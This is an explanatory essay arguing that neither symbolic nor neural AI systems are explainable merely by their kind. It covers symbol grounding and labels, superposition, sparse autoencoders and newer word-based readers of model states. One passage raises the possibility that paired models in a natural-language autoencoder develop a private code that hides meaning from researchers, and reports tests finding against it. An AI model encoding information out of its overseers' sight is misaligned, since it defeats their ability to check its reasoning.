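# Why both neural and symbolic AI systems are hard to explain

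## Symbolic and subsymbolic systems, and what an explanation has to do

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long divided their systems into symbolic and subsymbolic ones. A symbolic system makes decisions by applying explicit rules to symbols, which are discrete tokens such as variables in a program, predicates in a logical formula, or nodes in a diagram. Chess programs that search through legal moves are symbolic, as are the medical expert systems of the 1970s. A subsymbolic system computes with many numbers, none of which has to stand for a concept. It is usually a neural network, which consists of simple connected units that add up weighted inputs and pass the result on. A training procedure, not a person, adjusts the weights until the outputs are right.

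People commonly think symbolic systems are transparent and subsymbolic ones are opaque. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies, gives the standard view that people could follow the chain of inferences in early rule-based systems, whereas deep neural networks are black boxes with millions or even trillions of parameters. In *Intersymbolic AI* (2024), Platzer even calls symbolic AI "self-explanatory", but grants elsewhere that people can interpret its parts in principle, though not necessarily at the scale they need.

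A machine may be opaque because it computes in terms people don't use, or because it computes with so much at once that we lose track. Neither problem is obviously unique to neural networks, and a very small example shows why.

### One decision, computed twice

A self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian in the road or if the traffic light is red. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), use this case, a simplified version of a real task in which a system looks at dashcam images and decides whether the car may proceed. Let p be 1 when there is a pedestrian and 0 when there is not, and let r do the same for the red light. As a rule, the whole thing fits on one line:

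stop if p or r

Now the same decision as a neural network. It has two inner units, h1 and h2, and each applies a step common in real networks, which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero:

h1 = max(0, p + r)

h2 = max(0, p + r − 1)

output = h1 − h2

An output of 1 means stop and 0 means go. There are only four possible situations, so we can check them all.

| Pedestrian (p) | Red light (r) | h1 | h2 | Output |
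|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (go) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (stop) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (stop) |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 (stop) |

The network's output matches the rule in every case, but neither inner unit stands for "pedestrian" or "red light". The unit h1 responds equally to a pedestrian and a red light, and twice as strongly when both are present, so it effectively counts reasons to stop. The unit h2 stays at zero unless both are present, and then it subtracts the surplus so that the output never reaches 2. The second and third rows have identical inner values, so somebody who could see only the inner units could not tell a pedestrian from a red light.

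These two units can be described in words, as in the last paragraph, because there are only two of them and the arithmetic is simple. Correct behaviour doesn't guarantee that a network's units can be described this way. A different network, with h1 = max(0, p), h2 = max(0, r − p) and output h1 + h2, also gives the right answer in all four situations. In this network the first unit does stand for "pedestrian", and the second stands for "red light and no pedestrian", which is a slightly odd concept but can be put into words. A driver couldn't tell the two networks apart by their behaviour.

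The one-line rule also has a gap, though a less visible one. We know what the letters p and r mean because somebody has told us. "Pedestrian" is a label, a human-readable name attached to the symbol, and the computation would run the same without it. The rule also contains nothing that sets p to 1 when a person steps off the kerb. A camera and a detector have to do that, and the link they create between the symbol and the things in the world it responds to is the symbol's grounding. In the systems that Marconato and colleagues study, a neural network learns the grounding, and it can learn a "red light" symbol that also fires for pedestrians while the car still stops when it should.

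### Where the two terms come from

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, describes a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns (symbols), joins them into larger structures (expressions), and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. Newell and Simon call the link between an expression and a thing in the outside world designation. An expression designates a thing if having the expression lets the machine affect that thing or behave in a way that depends on it. By that test, p designates the pedestrian, because the car's braking depends on the pedestrian through p.

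Newell and Simon's famous hypothesis, built on this definition, is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". For explanation, it matters more that the definition doesn't mention a human reader. Designation relates only an expression, an object and the behaviour of the system. Newell and Simon also state that nothing prescribes in advance which expressions a given symbol can designate. A machine could therefore be a symbol system and still run on symbols that nobody has a name for. Newell and Simon were nevertheless optimistic about inspection. "Neither machines nor programs are black boxes", they told their audience, since people had designed them and could open them up, and a look at a theorem-proving program in the light of a few runs would reveal its flaw. That seems fair for a program that its own readers wrote, but less obviously fair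 for one that a learning procedure produced, or one with more rules than any single person has read.

The term "subsymbolic" comes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who was writing when work on neural networks was still called connectionism. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) proposed that where a traditional program uses one symbol, a network uses many finer-grained "subsymbols", which are the activities of its individual units. A concept is then a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. One of the paper's examples is a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built in 1986 to turn English verbs into the past tense. People describe that task with words such as "go" and "went". The network represented "go" as a large pattern over features of sound, one of which was "roundedness preceded by frontalness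 and followed by backness". This property is definite, but most English speakers would never give it as a reason for anything.

Smolensky concluded that a complete, formal and precise description of such a system is generally workable only at the level of the units, and that any description in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. This hypothesis describes precisely what the difficulty would be, but it was about human intuition, and Smolensky acknowledged that he was formulating it without arguing for its scientific merits. It should therefore not count as evidence about today's networks.

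Smolensky argues that running a neural network as a symbol-manipulating program on an ordinary computer does not make the network symbolic, because the program's symbols stand for activation values and connection strengths rather than concepts. For example, a programmer who codes the stop/go network will store h2 as a variable. That variable is a discrete symbol, but it describes a piece of arithmetic that passengers have no word for.

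This is also why definitions that assume meaning from the start need care. Platzer defines symbolic AI as AI whose individual building blocks carry meaning, and subsymbolic AI as AI in which only the whole does. This definition stipulates that the parts of symbolic systems are meaningful, so the question "meaningful to whom?" never comes up. Platzer's own example raises it. If rain makes the road wet, and the road is not wet, then it is not raining. As Platzer points out, the inference holds whatever one means by raining. That is the great strength of logic, but it also means that a flawless proof cannot guarantee that the word "rain" in it refers to rain. Platzer treats checking from a picture whether the road is dry as an entirely different matter, better suited to a neural network.

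### What counts as an explanation

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, use a dictionary definition of an explanation as a statement or account "that makes something clear". What makes something clear depends on the audience, as their comparison of an AI system to a doctor shows. The doctor gives a patient a few telling indicators from the tests, but can sketch for colleagues the technical route from symptoms and test results to the diagnosis. Both accounts can be good for their intended audience, but neither would suit the other.

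Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* by imagining a semi-autonomous vehicle that fails to slow down for a cyclist. Investigators need a detailed record of every part of the decision to work out what went wrong. The driver, who has a second or so to act, needs to know only that the vehicle has not recognised the cyclist.

An explanation is an answer to a why-question that a particular person can understand and use. It should also be faithful, meaning that it gives the factors that actually produced the decision. If a car brakes for a pedestrian but displays "red light" on the dashboard, the explanation is easy for the passenger to understand but false.

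Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, thought that AI researchers were mostly relying on their own intuitions about how people explain things to each other, so he reviewed more than 250 publications on the subject from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) first reports that explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unspoken. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a fine answer if they expected her to leave it shut, but useless if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

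Miller also found that people rarely expect a complete explanation and instead select one or two causes from what may be an enormous number. One experiment in the review, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, used a short story about a Mr Jones who dies in a car accident on his way home. Although the story is only a few paragraphs long, a later diagram of it contains over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant. When readers completed an "if only" sentence about the accident, they mostly changed whatever was unusual in the story, such as Jones taking an unfamiliar route or leaving work early. Similarly, people explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals and not by the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both.

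The choice also depends on what the listener already knows. In another study, participants read a police report about George, a young man charged with assault after a school fight, and had to explain the assault to someone else. They adjusted their explanation to whether that person already knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight, and chose the causes they thought the person didn't know.

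It is unclear how far these findings apply to machines, because the experiments are mostly about people explaining accidents, illnesses and one another, and Miller argues for the extension to AI without testing it. Researchers also disagree about whether every why-question implies a contrast. Two of the philosophers in the review hold that people who ask out of curiosity want the complete chain of causes, and an accident investigator presumably wants it too. A satisfying explanation also need not be true. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo told people about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several separate ones. They tended to favor the single disease even when the figures they were given made the combination more likely.

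Still, Miller gives a reason to doubt that symbolic systems explain themselves. Showing someone a chain of causes extracted from a system is not yet explaining, because the person still has to find the relevant part alone. A printout of all the rules that fired is such a chain. Miller suggests that even a decision tree, which most researchers consider readable as it is, might need a second model used only for explanation.

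### The argument in five premises

Together, these points suggest an argument against judging a system by whether it is symbolic or subsymbolic. Here, a consideration is any single rule, model, feature or fact that affects a decision. Considerations interact when the effect of one depends on which others are present.

1. An explanation must use concepts that its hearer has.
2. A network's inner states do not come in such concepts.
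3. A symbol is no better unless its label is right and its grounding matches the one the hearer has in mind.
4. A hearer can follow only a few considerations at once.
5. Capable systems decide on many considerations that interact.

So neither kind of system is explainable merely because of its kind.

Premises 1 to 3 concern meaning, and premises 4 and 5 concern quantity. Either group is enough to support the conclusion, so a critic has to find a flaw in both. The conclusion is also fairly modest. Hardly anyone thinks a network is explainable just because it is a network, so the dispute is about symbolic systems, and the argument is compatible with many of those being easy to explain. The one-line rule, for example, is easy to explain to anyone who knows what its letters stand for and can trust the detector behind them.

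Premise 1 is too strong if it means that the hearer must already have the concepts. People learn new concepts all the time, and Miller counts learning as the primary function of explanation. A patient teacher could explain "both at once" to a passenger in a minute. The premise is safer if it means only that someone must first teach the hearer any missing concepts.

The second premise is empirical, and of the five it is the most open to challenge. A network can have a unit for "pedestrian", as the second of the two small networks does. Large networks can also contain features, which are directions or patterns of activity that respond to one recognisable property of the input. Superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, makes these features hard to pick out.

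One objection to premise 3 is that in hand-written programs the names are often right, because engineers choose the symbols, name them and connect them to the sensors. Marconato and colleagues think this is why people expect names to match meanings everywhere, even in systems that learn their own groundings, where nothing forces them to match. The purpose of the symbols also matters. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) separates two motives that researchers tend to confuse: wanting symbols as a common language between people and machines, and wanting them as abstractions that the system makes for its own use. A symbol that works well as an abstraction for the system may be useless for communicating with people.

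People can attend to only a limited amount of information, as the example of Mr Jones and his 30 causes suggests. The history of expert systems also supports premise 5. Beaudouin and colleagues recall that the rules of early expert systems grew too complex for users to follow easily, even though people had written them. By 1983, computer scientists were studying how to make such systems easier to understand. Beaudouin and colleagues conclude that any AI system can become too complex to understand, whether it is symbolic or learned from data.

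The best reply to premises 4 and 5 comes from Miller's own material. If people only need the difference between what happened and what they expected explained, a decision that rests on a thousand considerations may still have a short explanation, as long as only one or two of them account for that difference. Such an explanation will often be enough. For example, when the car stops for a pedestrian at a green light, people only need to be told that there was a pedestrian.

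But suppose there is a pedestrian and the light is also red. The car would still stop if either one were removed, so neither makes a difference by itself. Miller describes a measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern that covers such cases. The responsibility of a cause is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make that cause decisive. For a pedestrian at a green light, N is 0 and the responsibility is 1. When the light is red, N is 1, and the pedestrian and the light each have a responsibility of one half. If the rule has ten separate grounds for stopping and all ten hold at once, each has a responsibility of one tenth. We can still explain that decision by saying "there were ten reasons, and any of them would have been enough", because "or" is about the simplest way for reasons to interact. When some reasons count only in the presence of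 others, or cancel each other out, there may be no such sentence, whether the system is a list of rules or a network.

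## Why the inner states of a neural network do not read as concepts

The unit h1 in the stop/go network, which has only two inner units, responds to both pedestrians and red lights. Large networks also contain many units that respond to more than one concept, and there are good reasons why training produces them.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, compared two ways for a network to store concepts. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit. In a distributed representation, the arrangement Smolensky later described, each concept is spread over many units that it shares with other concepts. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and training changes the connections of all the units in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern has many of the same units, so the network also comes to associate gorillas with liking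 onions, at least a little. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans don't like onions, training removes the association from the units that all apes share and leaves it on the units specific to chimpanzees. A network with one unit per animal would need an extra mechanism to generalize between animals and correct itself in this way.

The drawback of a distributed representation is that no single part of the network stands for chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues point out that a dedicated unit works as a "handle" to which one can attach a name, and that a spread-out pattern is harder to name. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that each number in such a representation is nearly meaningless unless one considers it along with its neighbours.

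A single neuron in a trained network can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Even if we coined a word for "cat's face or car's front" and knew that it applied to a picture, we still wouldn't know whether the picture contained a cat.

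### Three features in two neurons

One explanation for such neurons is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks really do store more features than they have neurons. The arithmetic needs only two neurons and three features, say "pedestrian", "red light" and "cyclist". Two neurons give a flat plane of possible states, and a plane has no room for three directions at right angles. If the three features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is to space them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

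pedestrian = (1, 0)

red light = (−0.5, 0.87)

cyclist = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is what the feature adds to neuron 1, and the second is what it adds to neuron 2. To read a feature back, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds up the results.

| Present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading: pedestrian | Reading: red light | Reading: cyclist |
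|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red light | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cyclist | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Pedestrian and red light | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, it reads as 1 and the other two read as −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero, as the stop/go network does, removes those false readings and leaves the correct answer. But when a pedestrian and a red light are both present, each reads as only 0.5. When all three features are present, they cancel out, and the two neurons have the same values as on an empty road.

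No single concept describes Neuron 1. A value of 1 means a pedestrian alone, −0.5 can mean a red light or a cyclist, and 0.5 means a pedestrian along with one of the other two. The most accurate description is "pedestrian, minus half of whatever else is there", which is a formula rather than a concept. Pedestrians do not affect Neuron 2, which subtracts cyclists from red lights.

Training can settle on this awkward arrangement because it makes fewer errors when features are rare, as most probably are (very few sentences are about onions, for example). Suppose each feature appears in 5% of images, independently of the others. The arrangement is wrong only when two or more appear together, which happens in 0.7% of images. A tidier network, with one neuron for pedestrians, the other for red lights and no neuron for cyclists, would be wrong in 5% of images. If each feature appeared in half of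 all images, both designs would be wrong half of the time.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing in training. When features were common, their networks represented only the most important ones, each in its own dimension. As features became rarer, the networks packed in more of them, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in shapes such as triangles and pentagons. Networks without the step that sets negative numbers to zero never did this. The researchers say it's unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. They also made up the features themselves, so they knew what to look for, which nobody does with a real language model.

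Lack of room does not fully explain why neurons have mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models without superposition and still got such neurons. They explain this with an example in which a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally likely situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the model can predict the word exactly there but has three words to choose from otherwise, giving an average cross-entropy error of about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always has two words to choose from, and the error drops to about 0.7. Training reduces this error, so it favors the neuron with two meanings.

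### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

If the features are there but mixed up, a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may be able to separate them. Researchers run the first network on a large amount of text, record its activations (the values of its neurons), and train the SAE on those records without changing the first network.

The SAE has a long list of candidate features, usually many more than there are neurons. Its first half, the encoder, takes a recorded state x and gives each candidate an activity f, which is zero or more. Its second half, the decoder, has a direction d for each candidate, and tries to rebuild the state from a constant b and the active features:

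rebuilt x = b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + f3·d3 + …

Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

(distance between x and rebuilt x)² + λ·(f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, so that the SAE uses few features at a time, and λ sets how much accuracy is given up to use fewer features. Some newer versions, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active features.

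The red-light state from the table, (−0.5, 0.87), shows why the penalty helps. An SAE that described this state neuron by neuron would need two active features with a total activity of 1.37. An SAE with a direction for "red light" needs only one feature with an activity of 1, so the penalty pushes the SAE towards the real feature.

The penalty can also work against recovering the real features. For a pedestrian and a red light together, the state is (0.5, 0.87), and rebuilding it from the two real features incurs a penalty of 2. A new direction pointing at that state would incur a penalty of only 1. An SAE with spare capacity can therefore reduce the penalty by adding a feature for "pedestrian and red light". When that feature is active, the two separate features stay inactive, although both things are there. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic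 Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe a similar problem in language models called absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over part of the job of a broader one. They warn that an inactive feature does not mean that the information is absent.

The result is a list of directions and a record of when each was active. The directions have no names, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate each one most and guess what those texts have in common.

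The early results were impressive. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion recorded states of a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and studied one list of 4,096 features in detail. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable, unlike the typical neuron. It was still unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024), Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues showed that it could, extracting up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. Many of the features responded to the same thing in several languages, and in images as well as text.

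### Tests of the method since 2025

The simplest way to check whether an SAE's features belong to the network is to train another SAE from different random starting values. If they do, both SAEs should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tried this on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with about 131,000 features per SAE. SAEs with different starting values shared only 30% of their features. They concluded that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the network's states, not a complete inventory of what the model uses.

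In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They counted two features as the same if their directions were within about 45 degrees of each other. This is stricter than it sounds, because in hundreds of dimensions two random directions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

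Removing the reliable features also harmed both the reconstruction and the model's prediction of the next word far more than removing four times as many unreliable ones, which tended to respond to fragments of spelling or punctuation. The unreliable features were not pure noise, because those from one run covered much the same region of the space of states as those from another. They did so along different axes, as two maps of a field can have grids at different angles. An explanation that cites an unreliable feature therefore depends partly on which random numbers the SAE started with, but the 30% does not mean that most of what an SAE finds is made up.

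A feature that appears in every run could still be wrong, since every run might make the same mistake. To test for that, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial states from 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models. Four leading types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the states, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, which is not the case in real models.

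The same researchers then tested a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, comparing normal SAEs with restricted versions in which they held some parts at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on how well automatic descriptions fit the features, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. For one of the restricted versions, the result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because that version could turn each random direction by up to 37 degrees, enough in a space with thousands of dimensions to move it a long way towards a real feature. The comparison still shows that high scores on these tests can't establish that an SAE has found the features the network uses.

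SAEs also leave out part of the model's internal state. On Gemma, the normal SAEs accounted for about 85% of the variation, and the other 15% is lost if researchers feed the rebuilt state back into the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the effect of editing a feature then gets mixed up with the damage from the reconstruction. Researchers usually add the missing part back in, which makes the experiment cleaner, but the model then runs partly on something that no feature describes. SAEs that reconstruct the state better don't always preserve the model's predictions better, so the size of the missing part is not a reliable measure of how much it matters for performance.

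Simple methods often do as well as SAEs, or better. To make a model answer in a certain language, researchers can take its average state on texts in that language, subtract its average state on other texts, and add the difference to its state while it writes. In one benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, this method scored 84.5 on Llama 3.1 8B, while the same method with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods were applied to different layers, so the features may not be the cause of the gap. The apparent advantage of SAEs in sorting texts into categories also shrank once researchers tested the simple method more fairly. SAEs still have the advantage that researchers can browse the features without knowing in advance what to look for.

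Even an edit that works may not reveal how the model normally decides. The survey describes a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by pushing its state in a direction with two components. One component correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output. The other affected the output but was normally inactive. The push linked the two, changing the answer by a route the model doesn't otherwise use. An explanation based on this edit would have been easy to understand but unfaithful to how the model normally works.

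### Reading states directly in words

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a trained researcher still has to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and similar tools. Several newer methods describe a network's internal state directly in words, without first breaking it down into a list of features.

The oldest of these is the logit lens. A language model turns its last inner state into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the logit lens applies that final step to a state from an earlier layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this shows which words score highly partway through the computation. The method works poorly in early layers, which store information in a different form from the last layer. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which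 corrects for this difference. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in the state affect the words the model produces at that point in the text or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. The lens turns a single state into a ranked list of the words that the state makes the model likely to produce.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out a sentence about a painting. Partway through the layers the lens showed "nine", and in later layers "seven", though neither appeared in what the model wrote. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. When they swapped the "soccer" direction for "rugby", the model reported rugby.

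These inner states do read as ordinary concepts, but the part of a state that the lens can express as a short list of words never accounted for more than 10% of the variation. A good deal happens outside that part. When the model had to continue a passage in the past tense, it did so correctly although "past" appeared nowhere in the lens. The word appeared only when the question was about when the events took place. When the researchers suppressed the word-like part, the model still spoke fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The lens covers only concepts that are a single item in the model's vocabulary, so some of the remaining 90% may consist of concepts that take two or three words to say. The SAEs' missing 15% may also matter more than its size suggests, since here less than 10% of the variation mattered a great deal.

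Natural language autoencoders describe a network's inner states in whole paragraphs instead of single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first copy receives a state and writes a description of it. The second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone, and training rewards both copies when the rebuilt state is close to the original. On three Claude models, the rebuilt states captured 60–80% of the variation. Nothing in this set-up forces the descriptions to mean what they appear to mean, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The second copy did almost as well as before, which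 is evidence against a private code.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the user brought up vodka, as if the model had already inferred the user's native language. This led the researchers to training examples in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not. In another case, they used the newer method alongside the older one, checking a description against a diagram of how SAE features had influenced the answer.

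However, the descriptions are often wrong in their details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. Such false claims stayed about as common throughout training, a weakness that *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also notes. General themes are more reliable than specifics, and so are claims that recur over several neighbouring words. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could verify by reading it. The interesting claims are about what the model is "thinking", and there is nothing to check them against. Anthropic's team instead tests whether these claims change as expected when the situation changes, or whether editing them changes the model's behaviour. For instance, replacing the rabbit in a description with a mouse changed the model's planned rhyme about half the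 time.

A related approach trains a model to answer questions about a network's inner states, but researchers must already know the answers to the training examples. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents a single reader that works on the states of several different models, while most earlier readers worked only on the model they came from.

### What is left of the second premise

The argument's second premise, that a network's inner states do not match human concepts, is false if it is meant to cover every state. For example, when a model is told to think about citrus fruit, the state that makes "orange" appear in the lens is very close to a human concept. A more defensible premise is that most of a network's inner states do not match human concepts, and that people need a second model, which can itself be wrong, to find the ones that do. This weaker premise is enough for the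 argument, which only has to show that being a network does not make a system explainable.

Needing a translator to read a network's inner states does not seem to me a great problem in itself. We also need translators for foreign languages, and nobody concludes that the speakers have no concepts. The comparison may hold quite well for the features that turn up in run after run. But we can ask a foreign speaker whether a translation was right, whereas we can only check our reading of a network indirectly. Tests on artificial data show that a method can pass the usual checks and still miss most of what is there.

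Even if better methods produced a complete and correct list of a network's features, the list alone would not make the network a symbolic system. Ciatto and colleagues require a symbolic representation to have a set of symbols, rules for combining them in endlessly many ways, and a meaning for every symbol and every permitted combination. A list of features meets the first requirement. The second requires rules for combination, but an SAE only adds its features together. Because a sum has no order, "dog", "bites" and "man" would give the same total whoever did the biting, unless there were separate features for the biter and the bitten. The third requirement matters most for explanation, and the list doesn't meet it by itself because the features come without names.

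So even complete success would turn the network into a system with a huge number of unlabelled symbols. At one minute per feature, a person working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 280 years to look through the 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet. Automatic naming is faster, but even a name based on a careful look at examples can mislead. The best-known of these features, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, got its name from the texts that activate it most strongly. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, when that feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge.

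## What a label adds to a symbol

People who write rules or draw diagrams by hand name the symbols as they go. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) argues that these names are the main reason systems built this way seem easy to understand.

The post's example is a diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on cause and effect. The season affects the chances of rain and of somebody running the sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. A program can reason with this diagram, and its conclusions agree well with common sense. But if we replace every name with a random string, the mathematics and the program's behavior stay the same. Wentworth points out that the same diagram could describe how well somebody sleeps.

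| Node | Arrows come from | Pavement version | Sleep version |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | nothing | season | season |
| X2 | X1 | rain | room temperature |
| X3 | X1 | sprinkler | exercise |
| X4 | X2 and X3 | wet pavement | sleep quality |
| X5 | X4 | slippery pavement | productivity the next day |

Suppose a spring day has a 30% chance of rain and, independently, a 40% chance that the sprinkler runs, and that either one always wets the pavement. The pavement is wet on 58% of spring days (1 − 0.7 × 0.6). If we find it wet, the chance that it has rained rises to 52% (0.3 ÷ 0.58). If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the chance of rain falls back to 30%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water.

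Without the names, that last step becomes "given X4, learning X3 lowers the probability of X2 from 52% to 30%". We could check every line of this calculation and still not know how likely rain is. The arrows don't distinguish rain from the sprinkler either, because X2 and X3 have the same arrows going in and out.

Wentworth claims that interpreting a system just means connecting its internal parts to things outside it. People who study networks would be delighted to find a neuron that reliably responds to trees, because they would know what it stood for. To interpret a diagram in the same way, we would have to cross out the names and work out what each node responds to, and Wentworth thinks we are no better at this than at interpreting neurons. A node called "tree" may or may not respond reliably to trees, and the name doesn't help us check. Wentworth concludes that deep learning, the training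 of large neural networks, is no less interpretable than logic or probability. It may even be lucky that neural networks succeeded, because it is easy to think one understands a node called "sprinkler", and nobody thinks that about an unnamed neuron.

### McDermott's renaming test

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint decades earlier. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) criticized AI researchers for sloppy thinking, including their habit of naming parts of a program after the abilities they hoped it would have. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question", and that the person most likely to be misled is the researcher. He suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anybody still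 believes that it implements some part of understanding.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* retells another of McDermott's examples. A program represents the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second node G1073, the program contains only the statement that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious".

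McDermott and Wentworth have slightly different worries. McDermott worries that a symbol has no content beyond its name, as with the HAPPINESS node, which only has a link to another word. Wentworth's nodes may have a lot of content. The pavement diagram gives the right probabilities whatever we call its nodes, and the only trouble is that we can't tell what they are probabilities of. For the same reason, McDermott's test can't show by itself that a program is empty. A program that really understood English would also look unimpressive if its main loop were called G0034, and we would have to find out what it could do.

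### Replies to Wentworth

Many readers of the post objected that people who build a system by hand also fix what its symbols mean. Alex Khripin's example was a "season" value that comes from a calendar and a "sprinkler" value that comes from a sensor on the valve. Anyone who doubts one of these names can check where the value comes from. Another reader added that a neural network would be just as readable if somebody chose a meaning for every neuron in advance and set the weights to match. The small stop/go networks were built this way. On this view, deep learning is opaque because of the learning rather than the use of networks.

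This seems right, and Wentworth didn't really dispute it, but answered that we have to compare systems that can do the same job. Nobody knows how to write by hand a diagram that recognises trees in photographs as well as a network does. Such a diagram would also have to be learned, and the learning procedure would not name the nodes it created. Wentworth extended the argument to large programs written by people, in which variables come to represent something other than what they are supposed to. If somebody replaces a sensor that reports kilometres per hour with one that reports miles per hour, a variable called "speed_kmh" keeps its name, which is now wrong. Many ordinary bugs are like this, though they are easier to fix when a person originally chose the variable's meaning.

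Data often has labels too. If a hospital's table has a column called "blood pressure", a model that learns from the table has at least one variable with a known meaning, and removing the column's name would lose information about what the model describes. This is a fair objection to the idea that a model has the same content with or without its labels, but it applies only to variables labeled in the data, not to any that the learning procedure adds between the input and the output.

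Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, thought the post's point was true and important but its title was too strong. Suppose a probabilistic program needs 5 unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a neural network needs 5,000. The network is obviously harder to interpret. But if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice, and recommending the program as the clearer of the two would be misleading. Byrnes suggested it would be more defensible to use a title about how systems based on logic or probability "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

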